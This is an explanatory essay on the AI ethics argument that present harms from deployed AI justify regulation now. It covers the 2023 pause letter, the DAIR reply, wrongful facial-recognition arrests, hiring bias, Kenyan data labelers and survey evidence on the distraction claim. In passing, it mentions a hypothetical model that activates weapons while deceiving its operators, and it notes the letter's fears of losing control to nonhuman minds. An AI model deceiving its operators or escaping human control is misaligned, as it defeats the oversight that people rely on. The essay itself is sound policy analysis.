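# The argument from AI ethics scholars that harms already happening justify regulation now

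## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from researchers it cited

The argument from present harms is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use harm people, and that this is reason enough for governments to adopt binding rules now, whatever more advanced systems may one day do. The harms include wrongful arrests, discrimination, and badly paid data work, which is the labeling, rating and filtering of material needed to train AI systems. Most defenders of the argument are AI ethics scholars, who study the social effects of deployed AI. In March 2023, four of these scholars wrote the best-known short version of the argument in reply to an open letter that had cited their work.

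### The letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, better known as the pause letter. FLI asked all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

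Near the top of the letter, the drafters asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. The worry about propaganda applied to systems that already existed in 2023. The critics focused their criticism on the worries about nonhuman minds and loss of control, which involved systems that nobody had built.

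The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says 31,810 people have signed the letter. The signatories named in Communications of the ACM include neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not sign. Bengio and Russell advised on the text, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (FLI, 2023); most signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

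The letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote cites a dozen works in support. The first is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", written by researchers who rejected the letter.

### The paper and the dispute at Google

That paper was the work of Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its subject is language models, systems that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words are likely in a given context, and the authors ask whether such models can be too big. Energy is their opening concern. They cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. (That procedure included an expensive automated search for the best design. Training a single basic model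 of the time took about as much energy as a flight across America.)

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that web text overrepresents the people who write most of it. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Developers also collect so much text that nobody can document it afterwards. The paper calls this "documentation debt" and recommends collecting only as much text as the budget for documentation covers.

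"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model, the "stochastic parrot" of its title, as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, because people habitually assume that fluent language comes from someone who intends something by it. Text can then circulate with nobody answerable for its truth. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them".

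Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team together when they worked on the paper, which lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She told MIT Technology Review that she sent a six-page response to their objections and received only a request to confirm that she had complied. She then set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation. Gebru says the company fired her.

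Google then fired Mitchell in February 2021. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Google said it fired her for removing confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network. Mitchell had been using software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. These events explain why the authors had so little patience, two years later, with the idea that AI companies could police themselves, though they aren't evidence for the paper's claims about language models.

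FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended citing the researchers by saying that a citation means only that they endorse the sentence in question, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. That defense does not quite work, because the sentence is about human-competitive intelligence and the researchers had argued that language models understand nothing. The two sides do have some common ground on machines that imitate people. The 2021 paper ends with a warning of "extreme harms" from applications that convincingly mimic humans, and Bengio, explaining why he signed the letter, said that machines "can now converse with us and pretend to be human beings".

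### The reply

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major co-signed the statement. The four agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking AI output so that people or software can recognize it, and said they had made them first. In 2021, however, they had raised watermarking more as a question than as a proposal. They wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations they agreed with.

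The researchers accused FLI of ignoring all the harms already under way, and named three. First, companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms. Second, synthetic media (AI-generated text, images, sound or video) reproduce "systems of oppression" and damage the supply of reliable information. Third, power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

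The accusation is overstated, since FLI's letter did mention propaganda, jobs and "unelected tech leaders". But it did not mention data workers or the people whose writing and pictures the companies took. The researchers' own list of harms also omits energy use, which came first in their 2021 paper.

The reply's sharpest criticism was of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, and the very many people who may live in it, is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about existential risk, the risk that AI or something else causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and tied FLI to a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They also pointed out that FLI listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially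 catastrophic" effects, although eugenics has been hurting people since the nineteenth century.

The criticism of longtermism is only a partial reply to the signatories, though. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so a person can fear it without giving special weight to future generations.

The statement's most important point for regulation is that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to see a program as an agent, trust its output too readily, and blame the machine for what a company chose to sell. The authors applied the same point about responsibility to the direction of the whole field. FLI had written of giving society a chance to adapt, and the authors replied that the race toward larger models is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation can change.

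The researchers also did not want those decisions left to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants subjected to "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case for regulation in the DAIR statement looks like this:

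1. AI systems in use already do serious harm to people.
2. Identifiable people and companies cause that harm through the way they build and deploy the systems.
3. Rules can reach those people and companies and change what they do.
4. Where rules can reduce serious harm of this kind, governments should not wait to make them.

Therefore governments should regulate AI now.

The summary at the head of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* states that the harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". The call for regulation assumes that rules can constrain companies. It also relies on an unstated principle that regulation shouldn't wait when harms are already happening. That principle is probably the easiest part of the argument to attack, because it ignores the downsides of regulation. A rule can reduce a harm and still do more harm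 than good overall, so anyone who defends the argument in detail has to defend each rule separately.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's social effects, responded to the pause letter by saying that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The argument's four premises don't depend on this distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Even if the public can worry about both at once, police who arrest the wrong person because of a software match do the same damage regardless of how much newspapers write about extinction.

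The distraction claim supports a conclusion about priorities, that lawmakers should deal with present harms before, or instead of, speculative ones. Gebru and colleagues also want that conclusion, and say that concern should not focus on imaginary minds. To support it, they need either the distraction claim or a reason to think the future danger negligible, and their statement of about a page asserts both without much argument. FLI denied that lawmakers had to choose between the two sets of problems, which it called "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Mitchell was not persuaded, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

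People who argue for regulation can also cite present harm for two different reasons. They can treat it as sufficient reason to regulate, just as injuries from faulty brakes justify brake standards even if cars never get any faster. Or they can treat it as a warning that companies that cannot control today's systems will not control stronger ones, in which case they must explain how small failures lead to large ones. Gebru and colleagues treat harm as a sufficient reason, and could hardly use it as a warning of a catastrophic future they had called a fantasy.

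Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, held a view closer to the letter's warning. She had argued that widespread use of current AI could already worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters.

### The rules they ask for

In its summary, DAIR asks regulators to focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices". In the body of the statement, transparency means people can always tell when they have encountered synthetic media, and developers must document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Accountability means companies are responsible for making their tools safe and are liable for what the tools produce.

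Mitchell (2024) worked this out in much more detail in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. She proposed that developers of large systems show due diligence before they build anything, by reviewing earlier research and writing down the harms they can foresee. She offered a chart for this, in which developers have to fill every cell. Its rows are contexts of use (intended, unintended or out of scope), and its columns are users and people affected by the system (each intended or unintended).

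Companies would then use the chart to decide what to test. A company with a cancer detector would report results for women separately and, if the aim is to miss fewer cancers, would report the share of real cancers found rather than overall accuracy. Mitchell suggested that the law state what companies must show, such as fair performance across protected groups, and let them choose how to show it. Independent parties bound to secrecy could inspect sensitive data. She also asked for a place where tech workers could report bad practice, as financial whistleblowers can at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and for recourse for people harmed by AI.

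| Measure | Pause letter | DAIR statement | Mitchell's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training larger systems | Yes | No | No |
| Tracking of large computing resources | Yes | No | No |
| Marking or disclosure of AI-generated media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liability or recourse for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of training data | No | Yes | Yes, in confidence where sensitive |
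| Protection of data workers | No | Yes | No specific rule |
| Protection of whistleblowers | No | No | Yes |

Labor is the least developed part of the testimony. Mitchell counted crowdworkers among the people whose rights matter and wanted creators to be paid, but she proposed no rule on data workers' wages or working conditions.

Mitchell's position was more conciliatory than the DAIR statement's. She wrote that for current harms and existential risk, "the solutions are largely the same", because a model's behavior depends on its training data. By varying the data under controlled conditions as models grow, researchers could learn to predict both discriminatory output and far worse behavior, such as activating weapons while deceiving operators. Mitchell acknowledged a dispute over whether models can produce behavior with no counterpart in their data. If they can, her methods will predict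 bias more reliably than dangerous new abilities.

### Wider versions of the case

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender of the University of Washington extended the argument beyond language models in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which appeared in print in Scientific American in February 2024. They list harms including wrongful arrest, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also challenge the other side's evidence, arguing that corporate labs publish unreproducible work about systems whose training data they keep secret, and that this "junk science" misdirects regulators toward imaginary scenarios. The complaint about secrecy is fair and directly supports the demand for disclosure. Their description of language models as Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason does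 not fit later models, but the four premises don't depend on it.

Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) came out three days after the DAIR statement. The research institute backed DAIR and objected to the pause letter, arguing that it left the industry to set its own standards. This objection is a little unfair to FLI, which had asked for outside auditors and new regulators. Data & Society wanted enforcement power behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in October 2022.

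In an April 2023 report, the AI Now Institute identified the core problem as the concentration of economic and political power in large technology firms, which own the data and computing power that AI requires. It wanted companies to prove that they are not doing harm, much as makers of food and medicine must, and to face scrutiny before harm occurs. This position is somewhat more precautionary than the argument from harms already suffered. AI Now also disagrees with Mitchell about audits. It thinks that a policy built on third-party audits benefits the companies because it makes others responsible for finding the harm.

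The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised a simpler objection to the pause in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They argued that stopping new development does nothing for people whom existing models have already harmed.

### Two opposed views

People who put existential risk first argue that a society can compensate a victim of discrimination and amend a bad law but cannot recover from extinction, so even a modest chance of extinction should come at or near the top of the agenda. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The concern has lasted inside the industry. In July 2026, staff from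 rival AI companies asked Washington to support tools that would help the world "pace" AI development, though they did not ask for a pause (Fortune, 2026).

The wait-for-catastrophe view is sometimes a prediction and sometimes a policy. Some commentators responded to the pause letter by predicting that binding AI rules would come only after a disaster, which a person can believe and still deplore. Supporters of the policy think lawmakers should hold off on such rules until someone has shown severe harm, because they fear regulating the wrong thing too early. The AI ethics scholars answer that severe harm is already happening.

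## What records of deployed systems show about bias, surveillance and labor

The DAIR statement starts from the factual premises that AI systems in use do serious harm and that identifiable people and companies cause it. Police facial recognition is the best test of these premises, because government scientists have measured the software's errors and lawyers have traced how some of those errors affected named people. The records on automated hiring and data work are more limited.

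### Police facial recognition

Gebru helped produce the best-known early measurement of bias in deployed systems, five years before the DAIR statement. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each face by skin type on a scale dermatologists use. They ran the photographs through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

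Those programs are long out of date, and guessing a person's gender is a different task from finding a suspect. The lasting contribution was measuring accuracy for narrower groups. A single figure for all faces, or separate figures for men and women, would have hidden most of the gap.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests how well face recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person, which is the task that matters to police. In its tests of 189 programs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*).

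NIST has since refined the method and now compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. It sets each program's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then divides the highest group's rate by the lowest group's. False matches happen even with excellent photographs because some people look alike, and they can be more common for a group that had too few pictures in the training data. Missed matches depend much more on lighting and camera angle.

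Most facial recognition programs have shown some bias in NIST's tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A police department can therefore buy a much fairer program than it could in 2019, but it can also keep using an old one.

A tiny error rate still matters in police work, because police compare one picture with a whole database. Suppose each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match among N people is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 3 in 100,000 and 10,000 people of the suspect's own sex, age group and region of birth, that chance is about 26%. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, it is about 95%. (NIST cautions that some search programs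 do not work as a series of separate comparisons. The formula does not fit those, and they need tests of their own.)

One such false match led to the arrest of Robert Williams. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a poor still from the security video through a facial recognition program, which returned an old driver's license photo of Williams. Detroit police put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and a detective obtained a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for 30 hours. Techyes reported that the department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work".

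The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the lineup's handful of photographs with the same video was likely to select him too. The lineup therefore wasn't independent evidence, though it looked like it. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven people whom police wrongfully arrested after a lineup of this kind.

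The ACLU sued on Williams's behalf in 2021. While the case was pending, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking committed by someone who was visibly not pregnant. The city settled with Williams in 2024 and paid him $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. Detroit's rule addresses the step that failed, which gives some support to the premise that rules can reach the people responsible.

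The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives the latest count of people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match: 15. The true number is at least 16. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a false match, and Kentucky is not among the ten states the ACLU lists as having made these errors. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank.

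Osorio sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling shows existing law already covers some of these harms. If Osorio is right that the department's own policy treated a match only as a lead, the case also shows a weakness of voluntary rules.

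Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. That fits the laboratory results, but it does not prove that biased software caused the pattern, since police may also run more searches for Black suspects or keep more photographs of Black people. Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's lawsuit, is white. So is Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

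Kimberlee Williams's case is also a hard test for the premise about identifiable people. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that software had made the identification, but not whose software it was or who had used it. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her. The detectives compared the photographs by eye and never checked whether she could have been in Maryland. Yu and Wessler's account makes it possible to identify the detectives and the bank, but not the person who made the match. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that Jason Killinger's case in Reno also began outside the police, with a match by a casino's system.

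Facial recognition also affects people who are never arrested. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used it to look for shoplifters. Its staff confronted wrongly matched customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. False alarms were more common in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. More accurate software would have spared those customers, but it would not answer objections to surveillance itself, because it would make it easier to track everyone. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

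### Automated hiring

Researchers can test hiring software for bias by changing only the name on a résumé and seeing whether its ranking changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using 120 names, more than 550 real résumés and three language models that ranked the résumés against job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favored women's names in 11.1%.

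Each of those tests pooled many résumés, so the 85.1% measures how consistently the bias appeared, not how much it harmed any applicant. The direction of the bias also varies between systems. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open chat models whether to interview candidates, and added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Both results give employers reason to doubt that software ignores names, but neither supports a general claim that hiring AI disadvantages Black applicants. Neither pair of researchers examined a system in use at a company.

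In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a large seller of recruitment software (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The court rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). It allowed him to argue disparate impact, which requires showing that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

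The dispute over who is responsible matters as much here as the dispute over harm. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But the court also found that Workday could plausibly count as an "agent" to which employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing people. If courts uphold that theory, a software company cannot avoid liability merely by leaving the final decision to its customer.

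In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. He had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

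Workday's new filings show that little has been proved so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained contains no ages. It also says that applicants report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

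That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so rejection is the normal result with or without AI. A fair test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, at employers with the feature on and off. The court has not found that the software discriminated, and until somebody runs such a test, *Mobley* is evidence only that people have a plausible complaint.

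### Data work

People who prepare training data are easier to find than applicants an algorithm rejected, because the workers know who hired them. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender describe labeling toxic material as "repetitive and often traumatic labor" done by gig workers and contractors in a "race to the bottom" over pay and conditions. The best-documented case comes from Kenya.

For the Time magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) used contracts, pay slips and interviews to reconstruct a project that began in late 2021. OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture, in order to train a filter to detect such text. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama said the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits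 and supervisors.

Some labelers earned more than the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time, and some earned less. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They described the counseling as rare or unhelpful, but Sama disputed that description.

Four interviews cannot establish how common the injury was, but there is more medical evidence about people who did similar work for Facebook. In 2024 a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 former moderators, most of them with severe symptoms, for a lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. The moderators removed posts from a social network rather than preparing data for a language model, though much of the material was similar. Because they were claimants, the share who were ill may be higher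 than among moderators in general. Even so, with 144 diagnoses it is very hard to describe the injuries as isolated cases.

DAIR has tried to fill the gaps by having workers do the research. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which it runs with German partners, data workers from countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany study their own workplaces. They publish the results as essays, films and comics, the first of which appeared in 2024. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, a former moderator in Nairobi, interviewed colleagues about trauma and drug dependency. Mophat Okinyi, who had worked on the OpenAI project at Sama, wrote about Kenyans who lost their income when the labeling platform Remotasks left the country. Workers can reach colleagues whose confidentiality agreements stop them from talking to journalists. But the project invites people who have something to report, so it is not a representative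 survey.

The labor rights organization Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). It recorded about 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression and insomnia. This sample was not random either, but it shows that the problem extends beyond one contractor in one city.

The facts about who was responsible for what are clearer here than in hiring. OpenAI chose the task and the contractor, and Sama set the wages and ran the counseling. The legal question is whether a company is responsible for working conditions at its contractor. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the former moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although Sama had employed them. The court did not decide whether Meta was liable.

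### What the records leave open

A well-documented case can establish that a harm happened, how it happened, and who made the decisions along the way. Sometimes it can also establish what would have happened otherwise. Police in Maryland had no reason to suspect Kimberlee Williams before facial recognition software produced her name. The same is true of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false match by police in North Dakota (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Without the software, neither woman would have been jailed in these cases.

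The known wrongful arrests don't show how often facial recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person. To calculate that rate, a researcher would need to know how many searches police run, how many lead to arrests and how many of those arrests are mistaken. Counts of the known cases also differ. The Federation of American Scientists counted nine in March 2026, and the ACLU listed 14 people the following month. The real number may be much higher, because a suspect may never learn that software was involved. Maryland police did not tell the court about the search that led them to Kimberlee Williams. The rate could still be low if police run a great many searches, and a list of wrongful arrests leaves out the crimes that facial recognition helped to solve.

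These gaps weaken the case for some regulations more than others. Justifying a ban on facial recognition requires some estimate of what the public would lose. The known cases are enough to justify a rule against arresting people on a match and a lineup alone, because it would only require the police to do some extra checking.

### Comparison with human decisions

The most serious objection to all this evidence is that it compares algorithms with perfection. Eyewitnesses misidentify people, recruiters discriminate by name, and judges are inconsistent. Removing a biased algorithm does harm if the person it replaces is more biased.

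In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) took about 758,000 cases from New York City in which a judge had decided whether to release a defendant before trial, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the large differences in leniency among judges. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. It could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the same time.

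The result comes from a simulation, and real judges may ignore an algorithm or follow it selectively. The researchers also designed and tested their algorithm in the open, which employers and police rarely do. But the study shows that automating a decision does not always make it less fair.

AI ethics scholars reply that error rates are only part of the comparison. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that secrecy and scale make some algorithms especially destructive. A prejudiced recruiter affects the people who apply to one company, but a popular screening tool may underrate the same applicant at hundreds. Workday's filings weaken this point a little, because they describe separate products that each customer enables and configures for itself.

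Secrecy is the stronger part of the reply, because people can contest a decision only if they know how it was made. Dillon told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and a search of license plate records found no sign of his car near the scene, but the police left both facts out of their warrant request. The recourse Mitchell demanded in her Senate testimony is meant for people in this position.

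Algorithms don't have to be secret, though. A researcher with access to a program can give it the same résumé under two names and compare the results, which nobody can do with a recruiter who has already read the résumé. Companies seldom grant that access. So although the comparison with human decisions is a good argument against banning algorithms from hiring or bail, it is a poor argument against making companies disclose and test them, since without the tests nobody can tell which algorithms do better than the people they replace.

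## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

Wrongful arrests and harmful data work give lawmakers a reason to act whatever anyone thinks about extinction. Many AI ethics scholars also claim that warnings of extinction leave less attention, money or regulation for people AI is already hurting. Bender repeated this claim in May 2026, when she called AI companies' alarm about their own products part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that hides environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The best evidence on the claim concerns public opinion.

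### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, all living in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

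Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed each rating, in points on its scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
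| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

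The warnings raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same, and on one measure in the first study it rose. People in the third study thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Only one result favors the distraction claim, the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). The third study was larger and found no such drop. Its coefficient and P value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall of 0.42 among Americans like those who took part. It had no British participants, so it didn't test whether Britons react differently.

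A more basic limit of the experiments is that they added stories about existential risk without removing any about present harms. People in the existential group read five alarming stories that the control group did not, but they did not lose a story about, say, biased hiring software. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result by treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

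In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages about AI risk for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The messages came from a pool of 18, three on each of six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

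The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaign and policy organizations. They take extinction risk seriously and want public support for reducing it, so their test results counted against the message that had moved them personally. They now recommend campaigning on jobs and on children's relationships with chatbots. If other campaigners follow that advice, their fear of extinction will lead them to talk more about present harms.

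It may not be the kind of talk AI ethics scholars want, though. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to discrimination and badly paid data work, also did poorly. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one matters a great deal. One line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

### Money, expertise and government agendas

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not measure whether foundations move their grants, graduate students choose other topics, or regulators give their few engineers different work. Any of these could happen without a change in public opinion. Trade-offs are also more likely in these decisions than in opinion polls, because an engineer who spends the week testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon cannot spend it testing a hiring tool.

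Measurements at this level are few and rough. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023, a few months after the most publicized extinction warnings, it gave $1.1 million over two years. Ford's annual funding of DAIR therefore rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. But this is one funder and one recipient, and foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the figures are weak evidence about later years.

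*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Google searches from the same period, which found that interest in AI ethics researchers and organizations mostly held steady or grew after the warnings. In the analysis's statistical model, interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright, one of the concerns in the DAIR statement. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and leaned toward the existential-risk side, admitted that the model was too simple to be accurate.

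Britain offers a clearer case of attention moving away from a present harm. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

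National-security priorities explain this change better than extinction warnings do. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, and a government concerned mainly with extinction would hardly have listed them. Days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, partly because it thought the text was too weak on national security. People worried about extinction helped create the institute and had long pressed governments to take biological weapons seriously. They probably influenced which topics remained after bias was dropped, but there is no sign that they asked for bias to be dropped.

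### The distraction argument in premises

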